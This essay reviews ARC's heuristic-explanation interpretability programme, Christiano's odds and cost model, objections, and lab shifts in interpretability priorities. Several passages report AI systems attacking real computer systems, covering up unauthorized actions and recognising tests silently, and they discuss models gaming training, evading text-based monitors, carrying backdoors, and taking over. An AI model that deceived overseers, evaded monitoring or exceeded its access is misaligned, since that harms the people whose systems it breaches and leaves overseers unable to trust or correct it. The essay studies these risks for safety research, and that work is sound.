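Winer applies ARC's informal definition of "mechanistic" to every part of a model. If two neurons fire together in 100 samples, for example, the estimator can't simply treat that as their usual behavior. He also loosely describes the aim as breaking a frightening object into pieces that can't conspire. Studying one neuron at a time would not achieve this, because deception could arise from how neurons interact even though no single neuron can be deceptive. The pieces therefore have to be simple and also, as far as anyone can tell, uncorrelated with each other.

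For real-world data, ARC allows itself to learn from samples, because that data was not designed to mislead anyone. To see what this could gain, suppose each input is a number from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown centre, and a model fails whenever the number is above 3. If the centre is 0, about 1.35 of every 1,000 inputs cause a failure. Counting the failures in 1,000 samples gives an estimate that is typically off by 86%. If we instead use those samples to estimate the centre and then calculate the share of the curve above 3, the typical error is about 10%. Counting would need almost 70 times as many samples to be as accurate. But this gain depends entirely on knowing that the inputs follow a bell curve, and nobody has a comparable formula for what people type into a chatbot.

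The fourth ingredient is a definition of good behaviour. Winer favours an AI that helps its users stay safe and learn about the world, and leaves hard questions to their later judgement. Training would have to reward the AI for making the world better, not for making users think it has, which he considers a real technical problem. He expects it will be years before ARC can test any solution.

### Why ARC wants to watch training

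Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way to scramble a program that hides how it works without changing what it does. More exactly, if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody can efficiently tell which of them a scrambled version came from. Winer argues that if a model's weights were scrambled like this, analysing them after training would be hopeless. ARC therefore wants to record structure as training adds it.

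Suppose a model learns from its training data that certain chemicals make refrigerators work better but destroy the ozone layer, and no human knows this. Under ARC's plan, this fact would enter the estimator's advice when it entered the weights. If the model later recommended those chemicals, the estimated risk of catastrophe would rise, even though human reviewers would see nothing wrong. Winer accepts that this is loosely like training a second model that is honest by design.

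The argument shows that finished weights could be unreadable in the worst case, but it gives no reason to think that ordinary training makes them unreadable. The compact proofs of 2024 all worked from finished weights, though in tiny networks. Watching training would also require developers to build the method into a training run from the start, so nobody could use it to audit a model that someone else had already trained.

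Winer suspects the advice might be a short recipe for producing the network. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing system, learned without outside data. A short program containing the rules of the games, the training algorithm and a random seed therefore fully determines it, but running that program means repeating the training. A longer program might produce the same network faster, and a series of such programs might be the explanation ARC is looking for.

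He calls many of these thoughts half-baked. He says that understanding some toy examples would be a big win, but that continued failure on them would be "a huge red flag". Christiano adds that ARC would give up on a method that scaled worse than training, and that explaining the *AlgZoo* networks would be a huge milestone.

One reader replied that a private tool had already computed the accuracy of the 432-parameter network from its weights. The reported result, 0.953019, exactly matched the figure from sampling. This is a reason for doubt, because sampling has random error, and reducing that error to one millionth takes about 45 billion runs. The exact match suggests that the tool sorted the mistakes in a sample into categories and added them up again, rather than predicting the accuracy from the weights.

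### Christiano's two bets

Christiano's case starts from the weaknesses of current alignment research. Developers penalise bad behaviour in training, but a capable model might learn to avoid the penalty by hiding what it does. Most researchers try to influence how models generalise from training, to block harmful actions, or to detect misalignment. He thinks the methods within each of these three groups could easily fail together. If very capable models learn to game their training however developers set it up, every attempt to steer generalisation fails. Monitoring can't block malicious actions once people can't recognise them even when somebody points them out. Detecting misalignment would then serve only as an alarm, and developers might have no good response to it.

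He estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He uses "break down" to mean that developers can no longer get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over.

Slowing AI development would then provide more time, probably months or years. Christiano thinks a four-year delay is less likely than not, even after dramatic evidence of danger. Urgent threats would occupy most people during the delay, and AI systems might still produce conceptual research that looks good but isn't. He therefore wants a backup plan ready beforehand. He also sees little reason to wait for more information about future systems. In 2016 he wrote down his best guess at what transformative AI would look like, and he thinks it describes the AI of 2026 well. He expects the remaining changes to be smaller.

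ARC's plan is his preferred backup, and it rests mainly on two bets. The first is that the no-coincidence principle applies to everything a computer does. In mathematics and physics, people have eventually explained nearly every surprising result, and he thinks neural networks differ only in being more complex. He considers this bet very likely to succeed.

The second bet is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour. Mathematicians have both discovered and explained surprising facts by hand. Training now finds far more complicated behaviour automatically, so ARC hopes a similar automatic search can explain it. Christiano puts the probability of this at less than 50%. It is also the harder bet to support from history, because mathematicians choose which surprises to work on, while ARC has to explain whatever training produces.

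He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals. To succeed, ARC would have to efficiently find explanations for trained models, including models trained on real-world data, and use them to answer questions that sampling can't. It would also have to do this before superhuman AI makes its researchers redundant. If we put the first bet at 90% and the second at 40%, the chance that both succeed is 36%. His 10% would then imply that, if both succeed, ARC has about a 28% chance of dealing with everything else in time.

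### What the odds are worth

Christiano estimates that ARC's work over the next few years would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by about 2% of its current level, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He doesn't show the calculation, but we can build one that gives the same result:

fall in risk = r × s × p × d + b.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | Current risk of takeover | 20% | Christiano's example |
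| p | Chance that ARC succeeds | 10% | Christiano's estimate |
| s | Share of the risk that success removes | 50% | Illustrative |
| d | Share of that benefit lost if ARC doesn't do the work now | 30% | Illustrative |
| b | Benefit from by-products | 0.1 percentage points | Illustrative |

The 50% would be right if existing methods had a 25% chance of breaking down and a takeover followed in 40% of those cases. That accounts for 10 of the 20 percentage points. The other 10 would come from developers who applied workable methods badly, and ARC's success might not help with those. The 30% allows for the chance that somebody else would find the same methods in time. The result is

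0.20 × 0.50 × 0.10 × 0.30 + 0.001 = 0.004, or 0.4 percentage points.

The next table changes only the chance of success.

| Chance of success | Fall due to the full plan | Fall due to by-products | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.30 points | 0.10 points | 19.60% |
| 1% | 0.03 points | 0.10 points | 19.87% |
| 0.1% | 0.003 points | 0.10 points | 19.90% |

At a 1% chance of success, by-products provide about three quarters of the bet's value. Without them, the bet would be worth a tenth as much at 1% as at 10%. At Matolcsi's odds of about 0%, by-products provide essentially all of the value. Christiano mentions "other smaller paths to impact" but doesn't estimate their size.

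Whether 0.4 points is a lot depends on what else the same people could do. Christiano argues that if every safety project with similar resources were as promising, enough of them would succeed to reduce the risk greatly. Fifty projects that each removed 2% of the remaining risk would lower it from 20% to about 7%. If ARC's researchers could lower the risk by 0.2 points over five years in some other way, then with the inputs above, the bet is the better choice if its chance of success is more than about 3%. Two people who agree about everything else should therefore reach different conclusions about the bet if one puts its chance of success at 10% and the other at 1%.

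Stopping a failing project early would lower that threshold. Christiano sees a significant probability that, if ARC fails, it will find out within 6 to 12 months. Suppose this probability is one half, and that ARC would then stop after one year instead of five. A failed attempt would last three years on average, leaving the researchers more time for other work. This would lower the threshold from about 3% to 2%, provided that by-products and other work both yield their benefits evenly over time. The lower threshold depends on ARC recognising failure when it happens. Christiano describes the bet as specific and falsifiable, but his post does not name a result that would make ARC abandon the plan.

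### Objections and answers

One reader disputed that there are any "existing methods" to break down, arguing that developers mostly build training exercises loosely related to good behaviour. The reader added that models from companies with very different approaches to alignment had been involved in recent security incidents at similar rates. Christiano answered that he counts adjusting the training exercises as a method, along with training on documents about intended behaviour and using a second model as a monitor. He probably has more faith in these methods than the reader does. If the reader is right, though, a breakdown is more likely than 20–30%, which makes a backup plan more valuable.

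The opposite worry is more damaging to ARC's case. Developers are not yet pushing existing methods to their limits, and Christiano thinks pushing them much harder could significantly reduce the risk. He calls this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC. In the calculation above, half of the risk comes from developers applying workable methods badly. A team that removed 4% of that half would match the 0.4 points without a breakthrough.

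Another comment argued that a model's weights can't contain what people want. Whether an employee has followed a manager's intent depends on the purpose of the request, what the manager was mistaken about, and how other people are affected. None of these are facts about the employee's brain. Similarly, a complete explanation of a model would not settle which of its computations count as manipulation and which as honest help. The commenter accepted that explanations could give strong assurance about narrower rules, such as never taking an irreversible action without confirmation.

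Christiano's replies to other readers answer part of this objection. An explanation of a chess network would never reveal that the network "isn't trying", but its estimated chance of winning would be lower in the games where it wasn't trying. Similarly, developers could ask how likely it is that an investigation of some incident would find something horribly wrong, and that probability should jump if the model began a takeover. This approach replaces a definition of human intent with a prediction of what investigators would conclude, so it fails if the takeover deceives the investigators. To cover that case, ARC would have to define what is actually there, such as the diamond itself, and not just the evidence for it, such as the camera image. Christiano says he has some ideas about this but is far from a complete account.

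A reader also asked why a model that games its tests wouldn't learn to game the explanations. Christiano replied that a model can behave in training exactly like an honest model, so a score based on behaviour can't separate the two. But the two models produce that behaviour by different computations, which a score based on mechanism could detect. This distinction is the right one if the estimator captures those computations, which is what the second bet is about.

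Someone else called the plan a bet on P = NP, the claim that whenever a computer can quickly check a solution, it can also quickly find one. Christiano said that ARC might well fail, but that its success isn't really related to whether P = NP. ARC needs only a way to explain behaviour that training has already found, not a fast way to solve every problem of this kind. A further comment raised a downside that the calculation leaves out. Anyone who can explain compactly how a model does something may also be able to build a more efficient model, which would speed up the development that ARC wants to make safe.

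### Start now, or wait for AI researchers?

ARC might also get its work done more quickly by waiting, because AI systems are taking over much of the work of writing proofs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, with 13 million lines of code and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Two months later, newer Claude models needed only 30 hours.

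Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*). Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who had led the work on compact proofs, also worked on the project.

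AI suits this work because nobody has to trust the AI. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that a small, verified program rejects any invalid proof, so an AI system can keep trying until a proof passes.

However, even if AI does the work of finding a proof, checking it still takes compute, and AI can't make the proof shorter than the shortest one that exists. A compact proof about every possible prompt needs some reason that covers huge numbers of prompts at once. Ordinary software usually has such reasons because programmers put them there. For example, a programmer writes a loop to stop at the end of a list, so it never reads past the end. In a trained network, small errors may cancel without any short reason, in which case no compact proof exists.

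Gross told Filan, in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, that he didn't think anyone would get compact proofs about deployed models without first training them to be more interpretable. For critical systems, he preferred to have an AI write a simpler program and to prove things about that program. Automated proof-writing therefore helps this alternative at least as much as it helps proof-grade interpretability, though only for jobs that a simpler program can do.

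Even for software, checking a proof can take too long. Checking time often grows much faster than the size of the code, and one proof in Gross's doctoral research would have taken over 4 million years. He blamed this almost entirely on inefficient checkers, which AI systems could help improve.

Making proofs easier to produce also makes it more important to state the right theorem. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the October proofs cover inputs under 64 megabytes on a mathematical model of one type of computer. In *The proof is in the spec*, written for a company that sells verification, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that the bottleneck is now choosing what to prove and under which assumptions.

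A proof of a modest theorem can still rule out many attacks. Gross gave Filan the example of a proof that a web browser never prints a page unless the user clicks "print". An attacker who could run any program through the browser could also make it print, so the proof rules out all such attacks. Evidence that unwanted printing is very rare would not rule them out, because an attacker can choose the rare input that causes it. Estimates with controlled error have the same limitation whenever someone is looking for the worst input.

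ARC's estimates have no equivalent of the proof checker. The estimator uses its explanation without checking it, so nothing would automatically reject a bad explanation from an AI system. For the rarest events, researchers would have to trust either the AI system or a theory of which explanations are reliable, and ARC is still trying to develop that theory.

Experiments on automated alignment research have avoided this difficulty so far. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave teams of five AI agents up to 48 hours to reduce problems such as deception and flattery in small language models. The agents proposed training methods, tested them and built on each other's results. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers proposed ideas for seven of the ten problems. On each of the seven, the agents found a method that beat the best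 human idea, after 6.4 hours on average.

The contest was uneven because the human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues also chose problems that public benchmarks can score, and distinguished them from research that is hard to supervise. Parts of ARC's programme resemble these problems. The accuracy of an estimate for an *AlgZoo* network can be measured numerically, and language models did much of the work in ARC's contest on random networks. There is no comparable score for defining "mechanistic" or deciding what a model should be aligned to.

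Suppose that two years from now, AI systems make a kind of research ten times faster. Two years of human work today would then save only 2.4 months later. That favours waiting, unless the period between useful AI researchers and superhuman AI lasts only a few months. For work that AI systems can't yet do reliably, starting now saves closer to the full two years. ARC's researchers would therefore do best to spend their own time on definitions and toy examples, and leave as much of the measurable work as possible to AI.

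In *Paul Christiano*, an interview published in November, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows AI development. The interview also describes the hope that AI systems will work out how to align superintelligence while progress is accelerating. If development is that fast, ARC could need the finished method before it knows whether its bet has failed.

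## Where money, staff and laboratory priorities have gone since 2024

A survey of AI safety research estimates that the equivalent of only one to ten full-time staff work on heuristic explanations, the research Christiano returned to lead. The survey's entry, *Heuristic explanations*, is undated but lists work from as late as November 2025. Interpretability as a whole attracts far more money, and OpenAI recently considered paying more than $5 billion for one company in the field. Most of the new support has gone to tools that help with current safety problems.

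### The small field of proof-grade work

The four researchers named in the survey entry have all worked on ARC's estimates. The entry also lists a paper on the no-coincidence conjecture by John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson, so ARC's questions have drawn some interest from theoretical computer science. But the entry makes the programme sound safer than it is by describing the hoped-for alignment methods as readable by humans and certified for the worst case. ARC doesn't expect people to understand its explanations, and its estimates only have to be accurate on average.

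In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano expected ARC to grow rapidly over the following few months. He advertised for a chief of staff and an automation lead, and planned another hiring round for researchers. Hilton stayed on as vice-president of research. Christiano still spends some of his time advising governments and AI developers, including one day a week at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body.

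The automation lead's job is to hand as much of ARC's technical work as possible to language models, and to secure access to models and computing power. If that goes well, headcount will become a poorer measure of how much research ARC does. Ten people with a large compute budget might do more of the measurable work than 50 without one, though they would still have to supply the definitions and judge the results.

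The estimate of one to ten staff covers heuristic explanations, not compact proofs. Gross and Agrawal, both lead authors on the 2024 compact proofs paper, have since worked with the company Theorem on proofs about ordinary software. Gross expected proofs to be easier there, and software has paying users who want it to be secure. Their choice is therefore weak evidence about whether proofs for neural networks can ever scale.

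The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects to keep working on theoretical problems until it becomes more pessimistic about solving them or grows enough to branch out. Its former evaluations project is now METR, an independent organisation that tests frontier models.

### Goodfire and the demand for explanations

In summer 2026, OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how their AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders spoke several times with Goodfire, a start-up that studies why AI models behave as they do. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, is one of Goodfire's backers.

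On 16 November, OpenAI named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that will assess its models from inside the company. The others are Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they will independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The assessors work in a secure on-site environment, under rules about what they can publish and when.

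Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September. Goodfire also has a possible conflict of interest, since it is assessing a company that had considered buying it. OpenAI's rules do provide for conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods.

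It would take little money to change the size of the proof-grade field. If a researcher costs $500,000 a year, ten researchers on heuristic explanations would cost $5 million a year, a thousandth of the price that OpenAI was considering for Goodfire. The comparison is rough, because a purchase price covers a whole company and its future sales, not one year of research.

### Anthropic's interpretability team changes course

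In his April 2025 essay, Amodei compared the aim of interpretability to a very precise MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. Several breakthroughs had convinced him the field was on the right track, and he hoped it would succeed before models became overwhelmingly powerful.

Full understanding of models is no longer the main focus of Anthropic's interpretability team. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) describes the old agenda as breaking networks into interpretable components and working out how those components interact to produce behaviour. Over the past year, the team has moved towards research that it expects to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

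One reason is that it may be getting harder to catch problems by reading what models write. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor that reads only text will miss more as models reason more without writing it out, so Lindsey sees an urgent need for monitors that read a model's activations.

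Another reason is the growing number of incidents to investigate. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or which details of the situation led to its decision, and then to explain the cause to the public. The team has worked extensively on such cases, including one from cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute.

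The team now concentrates on detecting misalignment that models don't put into words and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. It still does some basic science on how models think and how they generalise from training to new situations. Lindsey also wants to study thinking at different levels of abstraction, which doesn't require an account of every component. ARC wants to predict generalisation too, but from an explanation of the whole computation.

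*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) describes a tool made by training two copies of a language model together. One copy describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone, with a higher reward for a closer match. In Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model internally represented the situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. AI agents with the tool also did better than agents without it at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned.

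The training does not reward descriptions for being true. The two copies could in principle develop a private code in which the words mean something else, so the team checked its findings with independent methods. That is a sensible way to use an imperfect tool in an investigation, but it puts no upper bound on how often a model will misbehave on inputs nobody has examined, so it can't replace a proof or an estimate with controlled error.

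Before it changed course, the Anthropic team had an ambitious agenda, but it mainly sought components that people could interpret rather than trying to compute such limits. The change therefore takes few people away from proof-grade work. It may slow the supply of tools for finding mechanisms, which matters for compact proofs because they start from a mechanism that somebody already understands.

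### Are networks already legible?

Two months earlier, Nick Cammarata had argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that full understanding was closer than most researchers thought. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire and helped to pioneer the study of individual neurons at OpenAI, had long been pessimistic about understanding networks in detail. He now argues that he and much of the field misread the evidence.

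The evidence concerned neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. If this is right, researchers have to separate those concepts before they can study the network, and sparse autoencoders are meant to do this. Cammarata thinks most neurons have one main function and can be studied directly.

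His best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects a V shape common to both, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review article. In 2019, he and Chris Olah had also found a car feature that seemed to be spread across several dog neurons, and they thought it was a concept hidden there for later neurons to use. He now reports that no later neuron uses that combination of dog neurons.

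Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with design changes that researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. He found 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions represented broader concepts rather than mixing unrelated ones. For example, a smaller network had a single neuron for all kinds of car, where a larger one had several.

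The share of language-model neurons that researchers can interpret seems to have risen sharply since 2023. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started that year could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even by its most generous measure. He and his colleagues have since done preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Counting what a neuron does at positive and negative activations separately, they estimate the following shares.

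| What the neuron seems to do | Share |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |
| Two related jobs | About 7% |
| Not yet understood | About 2–4% |

Many of the offshoots come from what he calls recursive generalisation. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected two unrelated things. Watching it develop during training shows how they are connected, which fits ARC's plan to record structure as training adds it.

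Cammarata calls all this a working hypothesis and warns against taking the percentages too literally. They depend on how strong an activation must be to count, and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

### What the essay's critics say

Some researchers were enthusiastic, and one called the essay the most important AI paper of the year. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, Altman was also particularly interested in Cammarata's work during OpenAI's talks with Goodfire.

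Others were unconvinced. *Media Monitor* reports that Potts, who had defended interpretability against its sceptics in 2025, dismissed the essay as little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Hilton wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

Researchers could name the main job of 97% of a network's neurons and still understand very little of the network. A neuron with 5,000 incoming and 5,000 outgoing weights, each stored in 16 bits, has 160,000 bits of weights. A 20-word label contains perhaps 200 bits, or about 0.1% as much. Many of the other bits are probably noise that hardly affects the output, but a proof has to show that, and an estimate needs a reason for assuming it. ARC knows roughly what five of the 16 neurons in its 432-parameter network do, but it still can't calculate the network's accuracy.

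testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, summarises a companion study by Goodfire with more quantitative evidence. The study used a type of language model that runs only some of its parts for each token. When the researchers removed the weakest 92% of its neurons' activations, its loss, the prediction error that training minimises, rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that a small part of the activity does most of the work.

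For an estimate of a rare event, however, a 2.9% rise in loss may be a lot. Suppose the original loss is 2, measured as the average of ln(1/p), where p is the probability the model gives the actual next token. The loss then rises by 0.058 per token, or 5.8 over a passage of 100 tokens. The reduced model therefore gives a typical passage of that length a probability about 330 times lower (e^5.8 ≈ 330). The error for an unusual passage could be much larger.

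testingthewaters also recalls that interpretability was supposed to anticipate problems that models develop in unfamiliar situations. Labels based on the text that makes a neuron fire can't fully do this. If nobody's dataset contains the phrase that triggers a hidden behaviour, a neuron that responds to it may have a perfectly accurate label for everything else it does. Or it may be among the 2–4% that nobody understands, which would be 20,000 to 40,000 neurons in a network with a million of them.

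Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic also concluded, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, that neurons are easier to interpret than earlier researchers had assumed. The neurons they selected generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Google DeepMind found the same ranking for sparse autoencoders, which, unlike neurons, require extra training. Neurons also steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

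Shone and Dunlap's most interesting result for proof-grade work comes from comparing a model's neurons before and after further training. This helped them find hidden behaviours, such as backdoors, from the weights. They also examined methods meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, and found that most seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A test that only asks the model questions could easily miss the difference. But the comparison requires a copy of the model from before the change, and no such copy exists for a trigger that arises in the original training.

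If Cammarata is right, researchers could also write proofs without the unexplained error of sparse autoencoders, because a network's own neurons leave nothing out. Some error would return if they replaced a neuron's exact behaviour with a simple description, such as "responds to the Titanic". Nobody seems to have shown yet that these descriptions are precise enough to tighten a bound.

### What changes of direction are evidence of

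Laboratories and researchers have changed direction for quite different reasons.

| Who and when | What changed | Kind of interpretability | Stated or reported reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Gave up complete reverse-engineering as a goal | At large | Slow progress and persistent flaws in the tools |
| ARC, summer 2026 | Christiano returned and planned rapid growth | Proof-grade | A backup in case existing methods fail |
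| OpenAI, November 2026 | Took on Goodfire as an assessor after considering a purchase | At large | Security breaches during the summer |
| Anthropic, December 2026 | Moved its main focus to results within 6 to 18 months | At large | Harder monitoring and more incidents, among others |

A laboratory's change of direction is weaker evidence about feasibility if it would probably have happened anyway. Suppose somebody gives full understanding a 10% chance of arriving in time. They think a laboratory facing serious incidents would turn to present safety work with 80% probability if full understanding were feasible, and 95% if it weren't. Seeing the laboratory make that turn should lower their estimate only to 8.6%. If they put the first probability at 30% instead of 80%, their estimate should fall to 3.4%.

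The need for better monitoring and incident investigations would justify Anthropic's change at almost any odds of full understanding, so the change is weak evidence about those odds. Google DeepMind's change is stronger evidence because its team had tried the tools and was disappointed. The two decisions still shouldn't count as independent evidence, because both teams read much the same research and work for companies that release ever more capable models.

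Their experience is also weak evidence about ARC's automatic search for explanations that nobody has to read. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano regards the most ambitious mechanistic interpretability as similar to ARC's agenda, but he thinks ARC's approach is significantly more likely to succeed.

Commercial interest is even harder to interpret. OpenAI would gain from knowing why its agents broke into other companies' systems even if nobody could ever explain a whole model. A price above $5 billion for Goodfire could reflect its staff, its usefulness to customers or the wish to keep it from a competitor. Altman's interest in Cammarata's work is not evidence that the essay is right, though it does make the essay more influential.

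### The argument from neglect

Even if the large laboratories are right to concentrate on present problems, the next researcher might do more good in a smaller field. If every doubling of the number of researchers adds the same amount to a field's chance of success, one more person adds nearly 50 times as much to a field of 10 as to a field of 500. Joining the small field is then the better choice unless doubling the large one would do nearly 50 times as much good as doubling the small one.

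Google DeepMind advised that most additional researchers would do more good on pragmatic projects. That advice becomes weaker as more people follow it, because it was about the value of adding one more researcher. Anthropic's team has now moved in the same direction, so another pragmatic researcher probably adds a little less than in December 2025, and another ambitious one a little more.

Although Christiano complains about neglect, he writes in *Returning to ARC* that building scientific understanding should make up the large majority of alignment work, with "a bit of effort" for fundamentally new methods. If there were 1,000 alignment researchers and "a bit" meant 2%, 20 people would work on new methods, at least twice the survey's estimate for heuristic explanations. It is therefore consistent to think that most researchers should do something else and that ARC has too few researchers.

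But the assumption about doublings may be wrong for so small a field. Matolcsi spent more than a year at ARC without fully grasping the ideas of its two most experienced theorists. If newcomers need a lot of help from the same few people, each new person may slow the others down at first. On the other hand, a very small team may lack somebody with a skill it needs, so the eleventh researcher could contribute more than the tenth.

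How strong a reason the field's small size is to join it also depends on the plan's odds of success. If the odds are about 0%, as Matolcsi estimates, one more researcher adds almost nothing to the chance of success, however few there are already. Christiano's estimate is 10%, which would make the small size of the field a strong reason to join, provided ARC can make good use of another person.
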